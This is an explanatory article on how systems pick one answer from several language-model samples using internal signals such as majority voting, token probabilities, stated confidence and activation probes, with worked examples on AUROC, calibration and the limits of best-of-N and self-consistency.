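# Using a Model's Own Internal Signals to Choose Among Its Samples

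## What does it mean for a model to choose among its own samples?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. If you ask it the same question five times, it may well give two or three different answers. A system built on the model usually has to return a single answer, so it needs a rule for picking one, called a selector. Each complete response the selector picks from is called a sample, or candidate. Some selectors rely on an outside check, such as a program that tests each answer. Others use only signals from the model itself: the agreement among its samples, the probabilities it gives to the words it writes, the confidence it states when asked, and its internal activations.

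Researchers treat repeated sampling as one form of test-time compute, which means spending more computation when a model answers a question rather than during its training. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that more samples give a model more chances to produce the right answer. Finding that answer among the samples is harder than producing it, at least when no program can check the answers.

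### Where the different answers come from

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and write one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a single step with toy numbers. The model first turns the text so far into hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, one for each position. In the example, the list at the last position has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5, but in real models these lists are long. The model also has a learned list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies that token's list entry by entry with the hidden state at the last position, adds up the products and adds a constant for that token. The result is the token's raw score, or logit.

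The toy model belongs to a customer-service agent and has four tokens to choose from, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function with the name softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probability spreads out.

| Token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
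|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

A system can pick the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding and produces the same text every time under fixed conditions. It can also draw each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the toy agent would look up the order about 64 times in 100 and escalate the case about 20 times.

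The system adds each sampled token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, so small differences between responses grow. A response that opens with a calculation will probably keep calculating, while one that opens with a general remark about percentages may never get to a calculation. Commercial services add some variation too, because the way they batch requests can shift the probabilities slightly even when the prompt is identical.

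### Five answers to one question

Suppose a model is given this problem: "A coat costs 80 dollars. The shop raises the price by 25 percent, then takes 25 percent off the new price. What does the coat cost now?" The answer is 75 dollars, because the discount applies to 100 dollars, not 80. The model produces these five samples.

| Sample | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100. A quarter of 100 is 25, and 100 − 25 = 75. | 75 |
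| 2 | The price goes up 25 percent and down 25 percent. These cancel. | 80 |
| 3 | A rise and a cut of the same size leave the price where it was. | 80 |
| 4 | 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 80 × 0.9375 = 75. | 75 |
| 5 | Add 20, then take the 20 off again. | 80 |

One common method is best-of-N, which draws N samples, scores each one, and returns the sample with the highest score. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) writes the score of sample $Y^i$ as $s(Y^i)$, so the choice is $\arg\max_i s(Y^i)$. This definition doesn't specify where the score comes from, and the quality of the choice depends mostly on that source.

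No selector can return a correct answer that is not among the samples. Coverage, or pass@N, measures this limit: it is the share of questions for which at least one of N samples is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it for smaller numbers of samples from one large batch. If C of the N samples for a question are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them is

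$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and coverage at k is the average of this over all questions. For the coat, with two correct samples out of five, the chance is 0.4 for a single sample, 0.7 for a pair and 1 for any four.

Coverage can only rise with more samples. If each new answer to the coat question had an independent 40 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right 92 percent of the time after five samples and 99 percent after ten. But higher coverage doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the share of questions on which the selector returns a correct answer.

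### Outside checks and the model's own signals

For some tasks, a program can close most of that gap. Brown and colleagues checked code with test suites and mathematical proofs with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The verdict of such a checker doesn't depend on how plausible a sample reads. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) point out that few domains have a check of this kind, and that a wrong program can still pass a test suite because the suite is finite.

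Where no such program exists, developers often use a reward model, a second model that they train separately to score responses. It is still an outside check, but it can be wrong. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that a reward model may need as many parameters as the model it scores, can become unreliable on material unlike its training data, and has weaknesses that can let responses score well without being good.

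Developers can also prompt a language model to judge the samples. The verdict is one of the model's own signals if the same model wrote the samples, even if the prompt makes it look like an independent review. A different model's verdict is an external signal.

### Four signals

Choosing by agreement uses only the last column of the table. Self-consistency, or majority vote, groups the samples by final answer and returns the most frequent one, which here is 80, by three votes to two. It treats samples 1 and 4 as the same answer, although they reach it in different ways. It doesn't work for tasks such as essay writing, where no two samples match.

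Token probabilities show how strongly the model favored each token as it generated the text. In sample 1, the model may have put almost all its probability on "75" after "100 − 25 =", but spread it more widely at the start, where it could have approached the problem in several ways. A selector can average the probabilities of the tokens in each sample, or use the full set of probabilities at each step. Self-certainty uses the full set, measuring how far it is from equal probability for every token in the vocabulary.

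The third signal comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a follow-up message after each response to ask for the probability that the answer is correct. The number the model gives in reply is its verbalized confidence. In a variant called P(True), the prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, say 80 dollars, and asks whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability of "True" as the first token of the reply, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, P(True) would be 0.75.

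An activation-based score is computed from the model's hidden states rather than its words. A researcher collects past responses, labels each one right or wrong, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. For sample 2, the probe might take the hidden state at the last token, which can carry information about the whole response, and return a probability that 80 is correct.

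### What access each signal needs

Which of these a person can use depends on how much of the model is open to them.

| Signal | Access | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Text only | None beyond the samples |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens; for self-certainty, of the whole vocabulary at each step | None beyond the samples |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | Usually one extra call per sample |
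| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short extra call per sample |
| Activation-based score | Hidden states | Labelled examples and a trained probe |

Requesting an answer and a confidence together in the original prompt avoids the extra call for verbalized confidence. The model then generates its confidence as part of the sample, without a separate pass over the finished answer.

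Token probabilities, which providers return as logarithms called logprobs, have become harder to get from commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI cut the number of alternatives it reports at each step from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2, while self-certainty requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a setting GPT-6 Astra does not offer.

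Some providers are also removing control over temperature. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Users can still draw as many samples as they want from these models but cannot adjust how varied the samples are.

Hidden states are harder to access. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that most widely used commercial interfaces do not provide them. Probes are therefore an option for developers working on their own models and for anyone using an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Most users of the leading commercial models can use only agreement and verbalized confidence.

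### When the signal and the error have the same source

All four signals come from the model that made the mistakes. Whether that matters depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

Some errors are accidents of sampling, and the model's own signals can help reveal them. Suppose a response reaches "100 − 25 =" and the model gives "75" a probability of 97 percent and "65" a probability of 1 percent, but the sampler happens to pick "65". That low probability is evidence of an error. Other samples will rarely repeat it, and if asked how likely 65 dollars is to be correct, the model has a fair chance of giving a low number.

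Samples 2, 3 and 5 made a different error, which was to assume that equal percentages cancel. If the model's training has made that assumption a likely continuation, the error will appear often and its tokens will have high probabilities. A follow-up question may lead to the same reasoning again. But checking a proposed answer is a different task from producing one, so a prompt that asks the model to check "80 dollars" could lead it to do the multiplication it skipped the first time.

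The difference is clearest in the vote. If samples 1, 2 and 4 stay the same but samples 3 and 5 make unrelated mistakes and end at 65 and 85, there are still two correct samples and three wrong ones. But the correct answer, 75, now wins with two votes, against one each for 80, 65 and 85. Voting helps when wrong samples give different answers, but it returns a wrong answer when enough samples agree on it.

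Scores can also help or hurt. If the model, when asked, gives the original five samples confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, best-of-N returns sample 1, which has the right price, instead of the majority's wrong one. If the short, fluent sample 2 gets 0.95 instead, best-of-N returns its wrong price, 80. It would do so even in the version with scattered slips, where a plain vote gets the price right, because one wrong sample with the highest score is enough. Kang and colleagues warn of this weakness in their own measure, self-certainty.

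A probe is a partial exception because its training labels provide information from outside the model. With enough examples of confident mistakes, it could in principle learn to detect them. But when choosing among samples, it too uses only the model's hidden states.

The split among the answers also doesn't show whether the majority is right. Suppose the shop had taken 20 percent off the raised price instead of 25. The coat would then cost 80 dollars, and if the model answered 80 three times and 75 twice, the majority would be right. The split is the same as in the earlier case, where the majority was wrong, and only someone who has worked out the price can tell the two cases apart.

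## How can we tell whether a signal selects better than chance?

With the correct answers to a few hundred questions, a researcher can measure how often a selector returns a correct sample. But a selector that is right on 71 percent of questions may be working well or adding nothing, depending on how many of the samples were correct.

### The random pick and the ceiling

The baseline is a random pick, which is right as often as the average sample. On the coat question, a random pick is right 40 percent of the time, but the majority vote of the same five samples is always wrong, so a selector can do worse than chance. Coverage is the highest accuracy any selector can reach. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) points out that even an elaborate selector has little to gain when coverage is barely above the baseline.

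The share of headroom captured shows where a selector falls between the two:

$$\text{headroom share} = \frac{\text{selector accuracy} - \text{random accuracy}}{\text{coverage} - \text{random accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each. It is always right on 50 of them and always wrong on 20. The other 30 are mixed, meaning they have both correct and incorrect samples, and 40 percent of their samples are correct. A random pick is right on 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62 questions on average, and coverage is 80. A selector that picks a correct sample on 21 of the mixed questions is right on 71 overall, so it captures (71 − 62) / (80 − 62), or half, of the headroom. A selector that succeeds on only 5 of the mixed questions is right on 55 overall and captures −39 percent. The other 70 questions don't affect these shares because they cancel out of both subtractions.

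The share of the gap a selector closes depends on the baseline, so the baseline needs to be stated. If the baseline is the majority vote, and it is right on 66 of the 100 questions, the selector that gets 71 right closes 5 of the 14 points between the vote and the ceiling, or 36 percent.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula under the name oracle-gap recovery. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempted 500 software repair tasks eight times each. A single attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, and at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0 percent. The selector, which prompts language models to criticize and compare the candidates, reached 76.4 percent, capturing 78 percent of the headroom. In 89 percent of the selector's failures, all eight attempts were wrong, so a better selector could have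 fixed only the other 11 percent. The single-attempt figure comes from a separate run, so it is an estimate of the random baseline for those eight attempts, not their exact average.

### Ranking correct samples above wrong ones

Headroom share measures the result of a selection rule. Researchers usually measure the score behind the rule with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

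In the coat example, the model gave its two correct samples confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and its three wrong ones 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct sample with a wrong one, and the correct sample scores higher in all six, so the AUROC is 1. If the fluent wrong sample gets 0.95 instead of 0.5, it scores higher than both correct samples. The correct sample then scores higher in only four of the six pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.67.

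When there are only two samples to choose from, AUROC translates directly into headroom. If both samples are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. If exactly one is right, a random pick finds it half the time, a perfect selector always finds it, and a selector using the score finds it with probability $A$, the AUROC for samples of that question. The headroom share is therefore

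$$\frac{A - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2A - 1$$

An AUROC of 0.6 sounds respectable, but it captures only a fifth of the headroom.

### Same question or different questions?

The calculation above compares samples for the same question, as a selector does. Many published AUROCs instead pool the answers to all questions in a benchmark, so a correct answer to an easy question can be paired with a wrong answer to a hard one.

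*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with two questions, each sampled ten times. Nine samples of the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One sample of the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty samples gives 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong sample.

| Correct sample from | Wrong sample from | Pairs | Higher score |
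|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Correct sample |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong sample |

The 81 wins and half of the 18 ties add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The score separates the two questions well but is no better than chance for choosing among the ten samples of either question.

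Within-question discrimination is how often a correct sample scores above a wrong sample of the same question. Cross-question discrimination is how well a score separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how pooling mixes comparisons within and between questions:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

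Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which both samples answer the same question. It is 18 percent in the two-question example, but it shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With 100 questions, each with five correct and five wrong samples, 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same question, or 1 percent. With one sample per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC provides no direct evidence about selection.

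Zhou and colleagues measured the difference between pooled and same-question AUROC on real samples from five open-weight models, using two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. One of their scores, the logit gap, subtracts the logit of the twentieth most probable token from that of the most probable one and averages the result over the response. Its AUROC was 0.799 when pooled, but 0.583 for pairs from the same question. About 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions, so the same-question pairs had almost no effect on the pooled figure. By the two-sample formula, an AUROC of 0.583 captures about 17 percent of the headroom, whereas using the pooled figure would give an incorrect estimate of 60 percent.

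The 0.583 figure weights every pair equally, so questions with an even split of right and wrong samples count more. Weighting the questions equally instead gives 0.615. To measure cross-question discrimination, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of questions with different accuracy and found that the one with the higher accuracy also had the higher average score 74.0 percent of the time. This fell to 66.6 percent when they kept only questions with both right and wrong samples, and the difference from 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. Some of the apparent advantage of cross-question discrimination therefore came from questions a model always got right or always got wrong.

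### How far a pooled figure can mislead

A score can reach a high pooled AUROC without using the response being scored. Bulut took 192,315 public responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that published studies report for probes of hidden states. But on a mixed question, selecting the highest-scoring sample would always give a wrong one. Every wrong attempt scores higher than every correct one, because leaving out a wrong attempt raises the success rate of the rest and leaving out a correct one lowers it. On the coat question, the correct samples would score 1 in 4 and the wrong ones 2 in 4.

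Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the hidden states after a model has written only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled over mathematics problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95 percent interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The probe therefore did no better than chance within a problem, at least this early in the response. The interval accounts for the tendency of attempts at the same problem to resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues also account for this, using a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole questions at random and recalculates the result. Treating thousands of samples from a few dozen questions as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

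Pooling can also rank a worse score above a better one, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes. Suppose a new score gives correct samples of the easy question 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, while on the hard question the correct sample gets 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8. The highest-scoring sample is then correct on both questions. But the new score's pooled AUROC is only 0.19, compared with 0.9 for the useless score in the earlier table. It is so low because most correct samples come from the easy question and most wrong ones from the hard question, where all the scores are higher.

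*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) provides good evidence that confidence signals carry information beyond difficulty. It compared attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores and found that verbalized confidence still separated correct attempts from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. This isn't quite a test of selection, though, because two questions with the same difficulty score can still differ in other ways.

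Cross-question discrimination is useful for tasks such as deciding which questions need more samples or when a model should decline to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions to assess when models should decline, and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant withholding 52 percent of the correct answers. The published AUROCs don't show how well the same signals choose among samples for one question.

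### Why good calibration is not enough

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so that answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Calibration helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is useful for choosing between answers.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model makes two guesses at one question, one right and one wrong, and gives each a confidence of 1/2. It makes three guesses at another question, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/3. The confidences are perfectly calibrated, because half of the guesses at 1/2 and a third of the guesses at 1/3 are correct. But all the guesses at a question are tied, so choosing the most confident one is the same as choosing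 at random.

A badly calibrated signal can still select well. If a model gives every correct sample a confidence of 2 percent and every wrong one 1 percent, the numbers are badly calibrated, but best-of-N will pick a correct sample whenever there is one, because it uses only the order of the scores. A developer can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, but if their order stays the same, best-of-N will pick the same samples.

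Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found such a mismatch in practice. They tested four confidence scores with nine models on four sets of reasoning questions, drawing 30 samples per question. To measure within-question discrimination, they paired each correct sample with each wrong sample of the same question and counted how often the correct one had the higher confidence. They also used each score to weight the samples in a vote, and measured how many fewer samples this needed than a plain vote to reach the same accuracy.

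| Confidence score | Calibration error | Same-question pairs in the right order | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, so lower is better. The researchers first adjusted each score's scale to fit the data. The best-calibrated score was the worst at ranking samples of the same question and saved the fewest samples. Ranking the four scores by the pairwise measure gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved. Four averages are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that calibration error can be a poor guide when choosing a selector.

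Unlike AUROC, the formula Taubenfeld and colleagues print for these percentages gives ties no credit, so a score that is the same for every sample gets 0 rather than 0.5. This could make a large difference for a score with only two possible values.

### Best-of-N depends on the highest scores

With more than two samples, a good within-question AUROC doesn't guarantee good choices. AUROC averages over all pairs, while best-of-N returns only the top-ranked sample. In the coat example with the overconfident wrong sample, four of the six pairs were in the right order, but best-of-N still returned the wrong price.

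An invented example shows how this gets worse as the number of samples grows. Suppose half of a model's samples for a question are correct. The scores of correct samples are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The scores of wrong samples are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so they are lower on average but vary more.

The score of a random correct sample minus the score of a random wrong one has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. This difference is positive about 67 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67. A score of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean for correct samples but only two for wrong samples, so 0.13 percent of correct samples and 2.3 percent of wrong samples score above 4. Only about 6 percent of all samples scoring above 4 are correct.

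| Samples drawn | Random pick | Best-of-N | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 59% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | over 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 11% | over 99% |

Best-of-N beats a random pick when there are only a few samples. With ten samples it is slightly worse than a random pick, and with a hundred it nearly always returns a wrong answer, even though at least one sample is almost certainly correct. Each added sample is another chance for a wrong answer to get an extreme score and be selected.

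AUROC averages over the ROC curve and so loses some of the information in it. For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of correct samples that score above the threshold against the share of wrong samples that do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two curves with the same area underneath. If at most 10 percent of the wrong cases may score above the threshold, up to 80 percent of the correct ones can do so on one curve, but only 50 percent on the other.

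Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the curve and on $\pi$, the share of the model's samples that are correct. With very many samples, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes. If the curve starts at zero with slope $s$, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

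The slope is how many times more likely a correct sample is than a wrong one to reach the highest scores. If a fifth of the samples are correct and the slope is 4, accuracy levels off at 50 percent as the system draws more samples. In the invented example the slope is zero, so accuracy falls toward zero. If some correct samples score higher than any wrong sample can, accuracy approaches 100 percent.

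A selector's results with a few samples, such as four, can't reliably predict its results with many, such as 64, because the two depend mostly on different parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues saw this on a school mathematics problem, where best-of-N had similar accuracy with different scores at first, but the accuracies diverged as they added samples.

A weighted vote is less sensitive to one extreme score, but it can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with five samples, four of which give the same wrong answer. If the correct sample scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the within-question AUROC is 1, yet the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2. Shuffling the five scores among the samples would never change the winner, so the vote's result doesn't show how good the score is.

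## When does taking the most common answer work, and when does it lock in an error?

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing greedy decoding with self-consistency, or majority voting.

### From several samples to one answer

The prompt starts with a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. The system then draws several responses at random, and a program reads the final answer from each one and returns the most frequent. If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and there are $m$ samples, the result is

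$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The program has to recognize equal answers, because "75", "75.00" and "seventy-five dollars" would otherwise split the vote.

One question in the 2022 experiments asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two random samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues reasoned that there are often several valid ways to reach a problem's one correct answer, and they assumed that a model's mistakes are less likely to lead to the same answer.

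Taking the most common answer produced large gains on the models of the time. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the other models in the study improved too. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain. The method also worked better when the samples were more varied. On one set of algebra questions, a vote over ten random samples from a smaller model was right 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for a vote over ten responses from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses and so produces similar texts.

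These gains are measured against greedy decoding, which can differ in accuracy from a single random sample. On the same algebra questions, the smaller model was right 23.6 percent of the time with greedy decoding and 19.7 percent with a single random sample.

### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

For a fixed question, model and sampling settings, each possible answer has a fixed probability. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the samples approaches that probability.

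With enough samples, the vote is almost certain to settle on the most probable answer, as long as no other answer is exactly as probable. Suppose the most probable answer has a probability of 40 percent and the next one 30 percent. Eventually, every answer's share of the votes is almost certain to come within less than 5 points of its probability and stay there. The first answer then has more than 35 percent of the votes and every other answer has less, so the first answer wins.

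This argument holds whether or not the most common answer is correct. The vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick prove this formally and call the limit the modal ceiling.

### Two questions with the same accuracy

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each of two questions correctly in a single sample. On the first question, seven wrong answers each have a probability of 10 percent. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 40 percent, and three others have 10 percent each. The table gives the chance that the most common answer among the samples is correct, with ties broken at random.

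| Samples | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, one wrong answer at 40% | Coverage on either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 43% | 33% | 83% |
| 25 | 81% | 27% | over 99% |
| 100 | over 99% | 11% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% |

On the first question, the correct answer wins with only 30 percent of the votes because no other answer gets more than about 10 percent. On the second question, drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct (coverage tends to 100 percent) but less likely that the vote returns a correct answer (its accuracy tends to 0 percent).

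Accuracy on the second question doesn't fall immediately. With five samples, the vote is slightly better than a random pick because it tends to eliminate the rare wrong answers first, which helps both leading answers. The gap between 40 and 30 percent decides the result only with more samples. A test with five samples could therefore suggest that voting helps on a question where a larger vote would nearly always fail.

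How many samples it takes depends mainly on the leading answer's margin over the next one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound for a correct answer that is ahead of each of $M-1$ others by at least $\theta$. The chance that a vote of $n$ samples misses it is at most

$$(M-1)\,e^{-n\theta^2/2}$$

The same calculation applies when a wrong answer is the most common. For the first question, with a margin of 0.2 over seven other answers, the bound requires 328 samples to guarantee 99 percent accuracy, although the table shows that 100 are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples the bound requires, because the margin is squared.

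### How far the vote falls short of coverage

Bay and Yearick measured the modal ceiling on two public collections of samples. The first is from Brown and colleagues, who drew up to 10,000 samples per GSM8K problem from two of Meta's Llama models. The second has 256 samples from a small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model for each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500.

| Model | Questions | Single sample | Vote | Coverage |
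|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model answered practically every problem correctly at least once over enough samples, but on about one in eight it gave some wrong answer more often than the correct one. On MATH-500, the accuracy of taking the most common answer barely changed after about 64 samples. This method closed about 30 percent of the gap between the accuracy of a random pick and coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

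The MATH-500 results also show how much voting depends on errors being scattered. The 1-billion-parameter model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45 percent. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong but disagreed with each other.

Bay and Yearick suggest stopping after a number of samples on the order of the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This effective number was about 13 for the median MATH-500 problem. The rule is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for the margin between the top two answers. In the earlier table, the question with 3.6 effective answers takes far longer to settle than the question with scattered errors, which has 6.3.

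All three Llama models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Each model answered 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests, with 16 samples per question. On average, the vote was right 78.4 percent of the time and coverage was 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in 43 percent of cases (95 percent interval, 32 to 56 percent), so no selector could have helped in the other 57 percent. The 9-point gap between the vote and coverage applies only to 16 samples, because more samples would probably raise coverage.

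On some tests, models make so few errors that voting can correct almost nothing. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the admission test for American law schools and took a vote of five responses. With one response, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98.8 percent of 1,037 questions right, or all but about a dozen. Across the eight models, sampling several responses made no meaningful difference.

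### Voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examines the effect of voting on individual questions instead of the average effect. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. These are four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting backfired on a question if a vote of 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

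| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose that on six of ten questions the correct answer has a probability of 15 percent and some wrong answer is more likely, while on the other four the correct answer has a probability of 60 percent. A single sample is right 33 percent of the time on average. A vote over many samples is always wrong on the six and always right on the four, so it is right 40 percent of the time, even though it lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions.

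When the most common answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability below 50 percent, so voting lowers accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. When the correct answer is the most common of four options, its probability is above 25 percent, so voting raises accuracy by less than 75 points. The largest changes for both models come close to these limits.

A backfire rate above one half is therefore a poor argument against voting, since it counts a one-point loss the same as a 47-point loss. On most of the questions where voting lowered accuracy, a single sample would usually have been wrong too. But the rise in average accuracy isn't strong evidence for voting either. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and kept the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Qwen's accuracy went from 31.82 percent with a single sample to 31.79 percent with the vote, so its whole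 gain came from the 47 questions, which were easier for it. Llama's accuracy did rise on the 151 questions, but it started close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was higher on questions where more samples agreed. This pattern was much weaker on GPQA Diamond. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5 percent of 59 questions. Llama's was right on 28.6 percent of 35 questions, slightly less than when its samples agreed least.

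Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the majority answer of the first eight samples if at least six of them agree, and otherwise takes the full vote of 64. The rule matched the full vote's accuracy to within 0.2 points while using about a third fewer samples. Agreement helped with stopping early, but it didn't identify which votes would be wrong.

### How often do wrong samples agree?

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures how concentrated the errors are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples of the same question give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

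$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the two questions with 30 percent accuracy, it would be about 0.14 for the one with scattered errors and 0.39 for the one where a single wrong answer appears in 40 percent of samples.

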